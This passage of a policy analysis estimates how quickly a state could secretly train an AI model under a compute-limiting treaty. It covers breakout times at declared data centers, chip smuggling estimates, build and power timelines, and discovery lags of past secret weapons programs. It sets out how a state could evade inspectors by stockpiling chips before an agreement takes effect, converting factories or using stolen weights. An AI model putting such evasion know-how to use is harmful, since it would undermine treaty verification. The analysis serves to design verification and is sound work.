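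Rahman calculates the limit for a world under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. After corresponding with them, he assumes that chips still improve by 6% a year and algorithms by 50%, while budgets grow by 3%, since no agreement would stop progress completely. The limit rises from about 4.5 months under current growth to 740 days, or about two years. With partial restrictions, it would fall in between.

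The risk of discovery favors shorter runs. If a project has a probability $e^{-hL}$ of staying hidden for $L$ months and loses everything when it is found, the state maximizes $L\,e^{-(g+h)L}$, so the discovery risk $h$ has the same effect as an equal increase in the growth rate $g$. A state with no new chips or money, but with algorithms improving by 50% a year, would train for about 30 months with no risk of discovery. With a risk of 5% a month, it would do best to train for about 12.

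The state could use more chips and finish sooner, but Rahman points out that a larger operation costs more and is easier to see. He expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to choose long runs. A state that needs a particular model, rather than the best one possible by some date, has no reason to follow this calculation and would train until it had done the required number of operations. A covert project could therefore run longer than 8.6 months, and an inspectorate that treated that figure as a ceiling on $T$ could stop looking too soon.

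### What the run leaves out

A company does a great deal of computing before the final run. Denain and Wu found that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of research and development spending on computation at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data, and models the companies never released.

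These are shares of spending, so we can't conclude that a project takes ten times as long as its final run. Companies run many experiments in parallel and throughout the year. The timing condition depends on whether a covert developer would have to repeat them. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments, since it can read publications, study the leaders' models or simply learn that something is possible. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. If a state does have to experiment in secret, that time counts as part of its preparation, $P$.

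Failures also interrupt runs. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of Meta's OPT model, whose engineers could rarely train on 128 machines for more than a day or two before someone had to deal with a failure. Bugs can also force a developer to throw away a half-finished run. A covert team with little experience of large runs should probably expect more of these problems than Meta had, and it can't as easily ask the manufacturer for help.

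Reinforcement learning follows the main run. The model attempts tasks, and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever led to success. This changes the weights, so $T$ has to include it if the state needs the abilities it brings. It is also slow relative to the number of operations, because the model has to write out its attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in an appendix. At 10% utilization, a reinforcement learning phase with a quarter of the main run's operations would take as long as the main run at 40%.

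xAI provides the clearest recent example of this timing. The main run for V9, the model underlying Grok 4.5, had ended by late May 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026). On June 28, after a mid-June target for public release had passed, Musk wrote that reinforcement learning was still significantly improving the model. The extra training had therefore lasted about a month and wasn't finished.

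In August, Musk said that Grok 4.7 would follow Grok 4.6 in three to four weeks, after additional training on SpaceX data (Axios, *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026). He had also promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, but each run could take longer than a month, since a company with enough chips can overlap them. These are a chief executive's announcements, one of which had already slipped. They suggest adding at least several weeks to the main run, but they are not enough evidence for a precise figure.

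### Existing weights as a starting stock

A state that starts with someone else's trained weights can skip most of this, much as Iran's 60% uranium would let it skip about 99% of the enrichment work. Some weights are free to download, including those of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about $5 \times 10^{24}$ for gpt-oss-120B, which is four or five times the computation that the draft agreement would permit for a new model.

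The draft therefore sets a lower limit of $10^{23}$ operations for further training of existing models. That is a tenth of the limit for new models and about 2% of the operations used to train gpt-oss-120B. A small group of chips can reach this lower limit more easily. The 16 H100s allowed outside monitored facilities would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$ operations under favorable assumptions, but about ten weeks to reach $10^{23}$.

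Weights are also much harder to guard than uranium. If a state removes uranium from a declared store, inspectors who weigh what remains will find some missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place. V9 has 1.5 trillion weights, which at two bytes each take up 3 terabytes and fit on one large hard drive. A state that stole the weights of a frontier model could have that model without a training run, and inspectors counting chips would find none missing.

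The head start is harder to calculate for AI than for uranium. The separative work formula gives the exact effort needed to enrich uranium from 60% to 90%, but no such formula exists for getting from a downloaded model to a more dangerous one. Training a model of a given size for longer brings diminishing returns, and a state that wants a much larger model generally has to start over, though it can use the old model to produce training data for the new one. Denain and Wu report that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose.

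### Breakout at a declared data center

At a declared data center, the chips are installed and the power is on, so a state that breaks the rules there has almost no preparation to do. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, it would cross the draft agreement's limit for new models in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{4 \times 10^{19}} = 25{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about seven hours.

Some data centers are already much larger. The largest known to Epoch AI, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. The table compares the two sizes at 40% utilization.

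| Amount of computation | Operations | 100,000 H100s | 700,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for further training of existing weights | $10^{23}$ | 42 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Limit for new models | $10^{24}$ | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| gpt-oss-120B | $5 \times 10^{24}$ | 35 hours | 5 hours |
| GPT-4 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 6 days | 21 hours |
| Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 145 days | 3 weeks |

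The figures in the last column are optimistic, because developers lose efficiency when they spread one run over very many chips. Lee (2025) avoids this problem in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* by counting separate runs done in parallel. He estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-size runs a month as of December 2025, and expects another Microsoft site to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

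Several companies have enough chips for such a breakout. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers each used between 615,000 H100-equivalents (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) and 1.74 million (OpenAI) at the end of 2025. These fleets are spread over many sites, and the companies use much of their capacity to serve customers. An agreement might also let the fleets keep growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, which would cut the seven hours to less than two within a year.

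Seven hours sounds far worse than Iran's breakout time of a week, but the comparison is misleading. A state that completes a nuclear breakout has enough material for a bomb. A state that crosses $10^{24}$ operations has broken a rule, and its new model has had a quarter of the computation behind DeepSeek-R1 and one five-hundredth of Grok 4's. (The same number of operations buys a more capable model each year, so these comparisons will look less reassuring later.)

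Scher and colleagues deliberately set a low limit because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and they consider setting the limit too high much worse than setting it too low. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly treats computation as a way to pick out models that deserve attention. More computation generally improves performance, though sometimes in surprising leaps, so no single number of operations can mark where the danger begins.

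A state that planned to match Grok 4 on the 100,000 chips would have completed only 0.2% of its run after seven hours. The weights at that point would be of little use, and probably worse than those of a smaller model designed for $10^{24}$ operations. If inspectors noticed after two days, the run would have reached about $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, still in the range of models that anyone can download. It would be too late to prevent the violation, but other governments would have more than four months to stop the state before it matched Grok 4. On the larger cluster, they would have less than three weeks.

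That margin could disappear if the state started from frontier weights. The draft agreement lets people keep using existing models, so a declared data center might well already hold the weights of the best ones. The 100,000 chips would pass the limit for further training in 42 minutes, or in about three hours at the lower utilization typical of reinforcement learning. How much more dangerous the model would be after a few days or weeks of further training depends on the model and the tasks, and is hard to predict from the number of operations.

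## The preparation before a covert run: chips, buildings and power

A state that trains at a hidden site, rather than breaking the rules at a declared data center, must first obtain chips that inspectors aren't counting, find somewhere to power and cool them, and connect them into a working cluster. Other governments can discover the project during this preparation time, $P$, as well as during the run. The fastest known build of a cluster of about 100,000 H100s took a little over four months of visible work, while most large data centers take well over a year.

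### Obtaining the chips

The best evidence on how easily chips can be diverted comes from smuggling despite US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median equals roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. A single developer with that many chips in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three weeks, though the smuggled chips went to many buyers.

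Epoch's researchers made the estimate in two ways. They first looked at chips leaving legitimate channels. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. The researchers lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then raised it to account for undiscovered schemes, assuming that between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power comes to light, with a median of 25%. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

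Epoch AI then made a second estimate, based on vendors inside China. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of vendors by a range for each vendor's yearly sales (generally 204 to 12,000 chips), and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000 chips. The published figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first.

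The total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) because it had no direct measurement for chips. The published range is also narrower than the range from either method, partly because averaging two uncertain estimates narrows the spread. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at a similar total, 452,000, but he built on an earlier think-tank study that also inspired Epoch's count of vendors, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

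Even so, smugglers clearly moved large quantities of chips without anyone stopping them. The amount in the public allegations alone is about what the world's largest AI data center held in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. But a substantial part of the smuggling became public. The alleged total is more than two-fifths of Epoch's median estimate of the amount smuggled, and a little under a fifth of its upper estimate.

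Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the second, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch treats the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most are newer models, but allows for the possibility that none reached China. Large cases may dominate the total because large schemes are hard to keep quiet or because reporters and prosecutors pursue them.

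The published dates say only a little about how long these schemes ran before their exposure:

- The Supermicro indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The indictment was public by the end of April 2026, so that part of the scheme came to light within about a year. The scheme itself may have started earlier.
- Megaspeed's imports ran from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, when press reports were describing the shortfall. The missing chips had therefore gone unexplained for less than three years, and perhaps much less.
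- The Financial Times reported in July 2025 on more than $1 billion of chips smuggled since April.

These dates may overstate the discovery lag, because officials can learn of a scheme before the public does. Epoch AI notes that the US Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the Supermicro front company long before the indictment. The list also omits schemes that nobody has found, which may make the lag look shorter than it is.

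The Supermicro dates also give a rough idea of how fast a smuggler can work. At the scheme's average price, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100-equivalents. If that pace continued, a buyer would have 100,000 in about seven months and could prepare the building in the meantime.

A state hiding a project from its treaty partners would face different conditions. Selling chips that the United States restricts is legal within China, so vendors advertise and journalists can call the vendors. A government that wanted secrecy would be unlikely to allow this. It could also take chips from its own companies without having to move them across a border. However, an agreement could give inspectors the right to count chips inside the country, which export controls do not.

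### Preparing the building

xAI built the fastest large data center on record, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. In the timeline of Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which relies largely on satellite images, the first visible work was a new road at a former Electrolux factory on April 24, 2024. The site had 100,000 H100-equivalents running by September 2, 131 days later. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a stock market filing by the company that bought xAI in 2026, gives 122 days for the same cluster.

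The two accounts of xAI's second Memphis site differ much more. SpaceX gives 91 days for the first cluster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to February 28, 2025, and has the cluster running by about October 19, 233 days later. SpaceX probably started counting at a later stage. The longer figure is the right one for the timing condition because outsiders could already see the land clearing.

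Other builders have been slower, including at a Texas site that Oracle equips for OpenAI (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*) and a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Chinese chips (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives build times of 18 to 30 months across the industry.

| Data center | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
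|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | New road at an existing factory | 100,000 H100-equivalents running | 4.3 months |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | Land clearing | 278,000 running | 7.7 months |
| Stargate Abilene, first building | Land clearing | 127,000 running | 16 months |
| Huawei Horinger, first building | Land clearing | 19,000 running | 20 months |
| Industry benchmark for 100 megawatts on empty land (SpaceX) | Unspecified | Online | About 2 years |
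| Most data centers (Federation of American Scientists) | Concept | Commissioning | 18–30 months |

Even the satellite timelines leave out some of the preparation. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI got a head start on Colossus by taking chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla. The 131 days therefore don't include all the time it took to get the chips. At Abilene, a 200-megawatt substation had been on the site since 2022. A state working in secret would also have to obtain chips and power, unless it already had them.

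Builders' schedules can be much too optimistic. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, said it would finish a 100-megawatt site in Ajman within 15 months. Six months later it promised only to finish a first phase by December 2026. Satellite images also contradicted its April 2025 claim that the steel structures were complete, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

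Much larger sites take even longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for sites to reach one gigawatt of capacity after construction starts, including projections for unfinished sites. But a covert developer wouldn't need a gigawatt to match Grok 4, since 100,000 H100s draw only about 130 megawatts.

### Finding the power

Power was harder to arrange at Colossus than floor space. The existing substation next to the factory could supply only 8 megawatts, so the local utility provided another 142 through a new substation. xAI also brought in gas turbines, which helped it build quickly but could be counted from the air. It had been offered permits for 15, but photographs from a flight made specifically to look for the turbines showed 35 by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

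A smaller project could avoid this. Eight megawatts is enough for about 6,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, they would pass the draft agreement's limit of $10^{24}$ operations in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{6{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds},$$

or about five days. They could match GPT-4's training run in a little over three months, but would need more than six years to match Grok 4's. A state could thus commit a clear violation in a converted factory without any new power lines, although it could not train a frontier model there from scratch in a useful time. If it started from stolen frontier weights, 6,000 chips might be all it needed.

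The hypothetical state with 1,000 chips would need only 1.3 megawatts. The earlier example allowed 12 months to equip its building, which now seems long, since xAI equipped a far larger one in about four. Public trackers offer little evidence on sites of this size. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI acknowledges it will miss some obscure data centers, and that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power.

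The power a project needs also depends on which chips it uses. Epoch's figures imply about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the recent Nvidia chips at Abilene, 1.4 for the H100s at Colossus and 2.1 for the Huawei chips at Horinger. A state that could get only Huawei chips would therefore need about two and a half times as much power as one with recent Nvidia chips for the same computing capacity, which would make its site harder to hide.

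### Installing and testing the cluster

Once the building is ready, workers have to bring in the racks, connect them and find any faults. NVIDIA says training at Colossus began 19 days after the first rack arrived. That training probably used only part of the cluster, since Epoch's timeline has 25,000 H100-equivalents running on August 11 and 100,000 three weeks later.

Other installations have taken longer. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and the first building was fully operational in late September. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers fitting out the interior and installing the racks and network. For another Texas site, which it expects to take two years in all, it allows six months after the scheduled end of construction. These allowances are assumptions based on experience elsewhere, so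 only the Colossus and Abilene figures are evidence of how long the work took.

Adding preparation and training gives a first idea of how long a large covert project would be open to discovery. A state that matched the pace of Colossus 1 and then trained for 145 days would need about nine months. At Abilene's pace it would need about 21 months, three-quarters of it before training began. (The totals would be slightly lower if the state started training before it had installed all the chips.)

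Both paces come from companies that built in the open. Secrecy would probably slow the work, because a government could not hire contractors or order cooling equipment as freely. However, it could build on military land and ignore the permits that companies have to wait for. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

### How this compares with a secret enrichment plant

Preparation also takes up most of the time in a secret enrichment program. The state needs years to learn to make centrifuges, manufacture thousands of them, obtain uranium gas and build the plant. Enriching enough uranium for a first bomb then takes at most 14 months in the earlier examples.

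AI preparation is shorter than nuclear preparation mainly because the state can buy what it needs. Companies sell AI chips by the hundred thousand, and thousands of engineers know how to build a data center. Few suppliers sell centrifuges, and buying parts for them raises more suspicion than buying servers. Intelligence agencies could take three years to find a secret enrichment plant and still be in time to stop it, but if they took that long to find a data center like Colossus, the training run would have ended more than two years earlier.

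The gap narrows for a state that has to make its own chips. China is trying, but Huawei cannot get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. A state with no chip industry would need many years, much like one starting without centrifuges.

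### Preparing before the agreement begins

A state that expects an agreement could do nearly all of this lawfully in advance. It could buy the chips, install them in an ordinary commercial building and test the cluster, then leave the site out of its declaration when the agreement took effect. That omission would be the first suspicious act. $P$ would shrink almost to zero, and a project that would otherwise have taken 9 or 21 months would need to stay hidden for only the five months of training.

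Converting an existing building would have a similar effect even after the agreement began, since there would be no land clearing to see. Colossus 1 shows that this works at large scale. Other factories are also suitable. A planned OpenAI site in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw its power through a substation already connected to a Foxconn plant, according to Epoch AI. A state could choose such a site years in advance and keep a real factory running there until it needed the power.

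The main reply is that chips bought lawfully leave production and sales records. The manufacturer knows how many chips it made, and the sellers know who bought them. When the agreement began, inspectors could compare these records with each state's declaration and ask about any missing chips. The Megaspeed shortfall emerged from this kind of comparison, between the chips the company had imported and those Nvidia could find, and nobody had to locate the missing chips to detect it.

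The records would have to be very accurate, though. Epoch AI puts total deliveries of AI chips by late 2025 at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. A 1% error would be 150,000, more than the initial 100,000 in Colossus. Even honest records would contain errors, because chips fail and owners scrap or resell them. Inspectors could probably notice if a state was missing enough chips for a frontier run, especially if they checked country by country. But a thousand missing chips would be less than 0.01% of the total and could easily look like a paperwork mistake.

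Checks at delivery cannot replace this accounting. One smuggling broker arranged a $120 million order, large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still counts that broker's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted.

Existing records also have large gaps. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a know-your-customer scheme requiring sellers to identify their buyers. The government that might be cheating would hold the records for domestically made chips. Horinger already runs Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, so even a domestic chip industry much smaller than Nvidia can equip a large data center.

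The smuggled chips make this problem worse, because China already has them and their sales records are false or missing. Epoch's range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so if China and the United States signed an agreement now, inspectors could not tell from the public evidence whether a declaration had left out 100,000 chips. They would have to establish the opening inventory by other means, such as visiting data centers and tracing the largest known diversions. Governments could reduce the problem by registering chip sales before they agree on limits. That would not account for the chips already missing, but as those aged and broke down, a state would find it harder to replace them without leaving a record.

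## How long past secret weapons programs went undiscovered

Nobody has yet caught a state secretly training a model on unregistered chips, so the best evidence about the discovery lag, $D$, comes from secret weapons programs. In nine major cases, foreigners first suspected the program a median of about three years after it began, and identified it with confidence after a median of about six. The lag to confident identification ranged from two to sixteen years.

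These figures depend on what counts as a start and as a discovery. In the table, the start is the first decision or act that belonged to the secret project itself. Suspicion counts only if it concerned that project, not just the country's ambitions. For example, several governments suspected Iraq of wanting a bomb before its secret enrichment program existed. A project counts as identified once another government or an inspectorate correctly concluded what it was. Where accounts differ, the table gives the alternatives.

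| Program | Start | First foreign suspicion | Confident identification | Public exposure | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Dimona reactor | October 1957 | July 1960 | December 1960 | December 1960 | A visiting American nuclear engineer |
| South Africa: bomb | 1974 (or 1977–78) | By 1976 | August 1977 | August 1977 (test site), March 1993 (bombs) | Satellite photographs |
| Iraq: enrichment | 1982 | About 1989 | June–July 1991 | July 1991 | A defector, then inspectors |
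| Libya: centrifuges | July 1995 (or 1997) | April 2000 | October 2003 (or 2002) | December 2003 | Spying on the supplier and a seized cargo |
| North Korea: enrichment | About 1997 (1996–2000) | About 1999 | November 2010 (or 2002) | October 2002 (accusation), November 2010 (plant) | A tour that North Korea gave to American visitors |
| Soviet Union: Biopreparat | 1973 | 1980 | October 1989 | 1992 | A defector |
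| Syria: reactor | 2001 | About 2006 | Spring 2007 | September 2007 to April 2008 | Photographs from inside the building |
| Iran: Natanz | About 2000 (centrifuge work from 1985) | By 2002 | 2002 | August 2002 | Disputed: Western intelligence or an opposition group |
| Iran: Fordow | About 2006 (2002–07) | About 2007 | Early 2009 | September 2009 | Western intelligence |

### Israel's reactor at Dimona

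In October 1957 Shimon Peres, then a senior official in Israel's defense ministry, signed a secret deal with France for a large reactor. Reactors of this type make plutonium, which can replace highly enriched uranium in a bomb. Construction began in early 1958 near Dimona, in the Negev desert.

In late July 1960, an American told the US embassy in Tel Aviv that French workers were building a large reactor near Beersheba. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive. He worked for the company that had installed a much smaller research reactor for Israel under an open agreement with the United States. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, identify the embassy's report of this conversation as the earliest declassified US document that mentions Dimona.

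US officials were slow to follow up. The report took weeks to reach the government's nuclear specialists, and the State Department sent out their questions in October at only routine priority. Meanwhile, the US ambassador had seen the construction site from a helicopter and asked his Israeli host, Addy Cohen, what it was. Cohen told him it was a textile plant, an answer he much later said he had made up on the spot. In Paris, a French official denied that his atomic energy commission was helping Israel build a power reactor. This was literally true, because the Dimona reactor was not meant to generate power.

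The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* says that Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, supplied the final "proof". While visiting as a guest of Israel's atomic energy commission, he noticed that the country was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared projects needed. Someone at a research institute also mentioned, to his guide's distress, that one laboratory expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. On December 1, Gomberg told US officials in Washington what he had learned. A week later, US intelligence agencies concluded that Israel was building a reactor complex and that at least one of its main purposes was to make plutonium for weapons. Newspapers reported the story before Christmas.

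So the United States identified the project 38 months after the deal with France, and almost three years after construction began. But the officials who reviewed the failure in January 1961 found that parts of the government had held revealing information since April 1958, just months into construction:

- The head of Israel's atomic energy commission told a US diplomat that month about plans for an "experimental" reactor. US analysts assumed he meant the small American one.
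- In June 1959 Norway's foreign ministry told a US official that Norway was selling Israel heavy water, which the reactor needed. The memo never got past the middle levels of the State Department and the US Atomic Energy Commission.
- In mid-1959 a report about the site in the Negev did reach intelligence analysts. They discounted it because something else in the same report was demonstrably untrue.

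Most of the lag therefore came after the first evidence arrived. Dino Brugioni, a retired CIA photo analyst, claimed that U-2 spy planes photographed the excavations in 1958, that analysts judged the site "probable" nuclear, and that President Eisenhower saw the pictures and did not react. Cohen and Burr leave open whether Eisenhower chose to ignore the evidence. If Brugioni was right, the first suspicion came within months.

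The real discovery arguably came much later. An Atomic Energy Commission (1960) intelligence report that December confirmed the reactor complex but still listed research and electric power as possible purposes. Getting bomb material from a reactor also requires a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from the used fuel. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe a single US report from the same month that correctly said Dimona would have one. All the later reports they know of treated the question as unsettled until the late 1960s, by which time Israel was on the threshold of having the bomb. Inspectors of an AI agreement could face the same problem if they knew a data center existed but not what was running in it.

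### South Africa's bomb

On July 30, 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. A second satellite made four more passes on August 6, and the Soviet Union immediately told the United States. Two days later, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to the British prime minister. The site had two 750-foot-deep shafts. A US official quoted by the Nuclear Museum was "99 percent certain" that South Africa was preparing an atomic test.

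Foreign governments found South Africa's nuclear weapons program before the country had any bomb material. Its enrichment plant delivered the first small quantity of highly enriched uranium the following January, so the planned test was probably a rehearsal without a nuclear core.

How early South Africa's program was discovered depends on when it started, and Barletta collects the competing dates. F. W. de Klerk, the country's last president under apartheid, and the IAEA officials who later checked its records both say 1974, when the prime minister approved a limited program. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's atomic energy corporation, says the official aim was peaceful nuclear explosions, for uses such as excavation, until 1977. Officials at the state arms company say the aim changed to building a deterrent in October 1978. On their account, the superpowers caught South Africa preparing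 a test a year before it decided to build a deterrent. The table uses 1974 because a peaceful nuclear explosive detonates in the same way as a weapon, and digging its test shafts looks the same in satellite images.

After this success, outsiders learned little. South Africa sealed the shafts and built six bombs in the 1980s. Richelson notes in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* that US agencies correctly judged in 1977 that they could delay South Africa from getting nuclear weapons but not prevent it. Yet they never penetrated the secrecy around the weapons program, according to the History News Network's *Apartheid Regime's Nuclear Weapons Program Eluded Outside Investigators*. The public learned how many bombs there had been only in March 1993, 19 years after the program began, when de Klerk voluntarily disclosed that South Africa had built and dismantled them.

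### Iraq's enrichment program

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons program from inspectors who regularly visited the country. Israeli aircraft destroyed its Osiraq reactor in 1981, and from 1982 Iraq worked on enriching uranium. Its main method used calutrons, machines that separate uranium's two main isotopes by bending a beam of uranium with magnets. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as wasteful, so Western analysts didn't expect anyone to build them in the 1980s.

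IAEA inspectors came to Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, about twice a year to check the declared reactor fuel. They did not visit the other buildings on the site where scientists worked on enrichment. The IAEA could in theory demand a special inspection of an undeclared building, but as Baker explains, member states thought this appropriate only when the agency already had credible evidence of a violation.

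By about 1989, some US officials suspected from Iraq's purchases abroad that it was trying to enrich uranium, but they knew little about where. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, US planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. A defector told US officials about Iraq's calutrons, which enrich uranium, and on June 28, 1991, inspectors photographed trucks rushing the equipment out of a base near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program nine days later.

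Iraq's program went undiscovered for about nine years, and it was found then only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost a war. After the invasion, Iraq also planned to seize the reactor fuel that inspectors were checking and turn it into a bomb, but Baker reports that allied bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, still includes Iraq in what it calls a good record of early detection. Iraq never made a significant amount of bomb material, but the war deserves more of the credit for this than either the inspectors or the intelligence agencies.

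### Two customers of A. Q. Khan

A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's enrichment program, ran a network that sold centrifuges and designs abroad. Libya and North Korea bought from him, and foreign governments discovered their programs in very different ways.

Libya decided in July 1995 to revive its nuclear work and received its first 20 complete centrifuges in 1997. It had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspected its declared research reactor, but the inspectors did not find the centrifuges. Britain and the United States began to uncover the program by spying on the seller, Khan. In April 2000 British intelligence noted that he was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. By 2002 it had a good picture of his network. In October 2003 the two governments had a ship called the *BBC China* diverted to an Italian port, where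 officials found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya had been discussing its weapons programs with Britain and the United States since March, and it publicly gave them up in December.

Confident identification of Libya's program took about eight years, if we date it to the cargo seizure. It could also be dated to 2002, since British officials were fairly sure by then. They kept quiet, at least partly because seizing one shipment would have warned everyone else in the network. Libya never enriched uranium for a bomb, so the delay did little harm in this case.

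North Korea probably began buying centrifuge technology from Khan in the second half of the 1990s. US officials had picked up signs of an enrichment effort by about 1999. In October 2002, a US envoy in Pyongyang accused North Korea of pursuing enrichment. The next month, the CIA told Congress that the country was building a plant that might produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year by the middle of the decade.

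American agencies then became less sure, and in 2007 a senior intelligence official told the Senate that they had only moderate confidence that North Korea was still working toward production on this scale. Nobody had publicly identified a plant. In November 2010 the North Koreans showed about 2,000 centrifuges in a building at Yongbyon, their main nuclear site, to a group of American visitors that included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The hosts said that construction of the plant had begun in April 2009, soon after they expelled foreign inspectors.

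Yongbyon was one of the most closely watched places on earth, and foreigners had been inside the centrifuge building back when it was a fuel workshop. Satellites photographed the building's roof throughout, but analysts couldn't see inside. Many specialists doubted that anyone could install 2,000 working centrifuges in 18 months without having practiced elsewhere, which suggests that an older plant was still hidden.

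The United States had found North Korea's plutonium reactor much sooner. According to the National Academies, US satellites detected it early in its construction in the 1980s and later showed steam rising from its cooling tower. A reactor that makes enough plutonium for ten bombs a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, roughly as much as a small city. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for the same number of bombs needs 10,000 square meters of floor and about 300 kilowatts of electricity, like many ordinary commercial buildings.

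This contrast can be overstated. By 2005, Syria had been building a secret reactor for four years, disguised as a plain square building without a cooling tower. That year, the National Academies judged that a state would find it "practically impossible" to hide the construction and operation of plants for making plutonium.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. The next year it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organization that made vaccines and other medicines. Many of its laboratories did make them, but they also developed plague, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. The weapons program employed around 30,000 people at its height, according to Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head.

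A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb, so a satellite photograph of a Biopreparat site showed a pharmaceutical plant. The treaty had no inspectors. Western suspicion of the Soviet program as a whole grew sharply in 1980, after reports that people had died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk the previous spring. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found the explanation plausible. (The anthrax had in fact escaped from a military laboratory outside Biopreparat, and more than 60 people had died.)

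In October 1989, sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the organization from the inside. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991, by agreement with Moscow. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and offered a peaceful explanation for everything, but the experts still saw much that fit Pasechnik's account. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the biological weapons program only in 1992. Alibek left for the United States the same year and confirmed what Pasechnik had said.

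Biopreparat's 16-year lag is the longest in the table. The program is probably also the closest match to a data center, because both look the same from outside whether their work is legal or not. The National Academies say that a covert bomb program would need at least several hundred people, any one of whom could expose it. South Africa's employed about 1,000 over its life and never more than 300 at once. Biopreparat had up to a hundred times as many, which weakens the common argument that someone will expose a large secret program. If it employed 30,000 people for all 16 years, the West got one decisive defector from 480,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a team of 300 could expect to keep its secret for 1,600 years.

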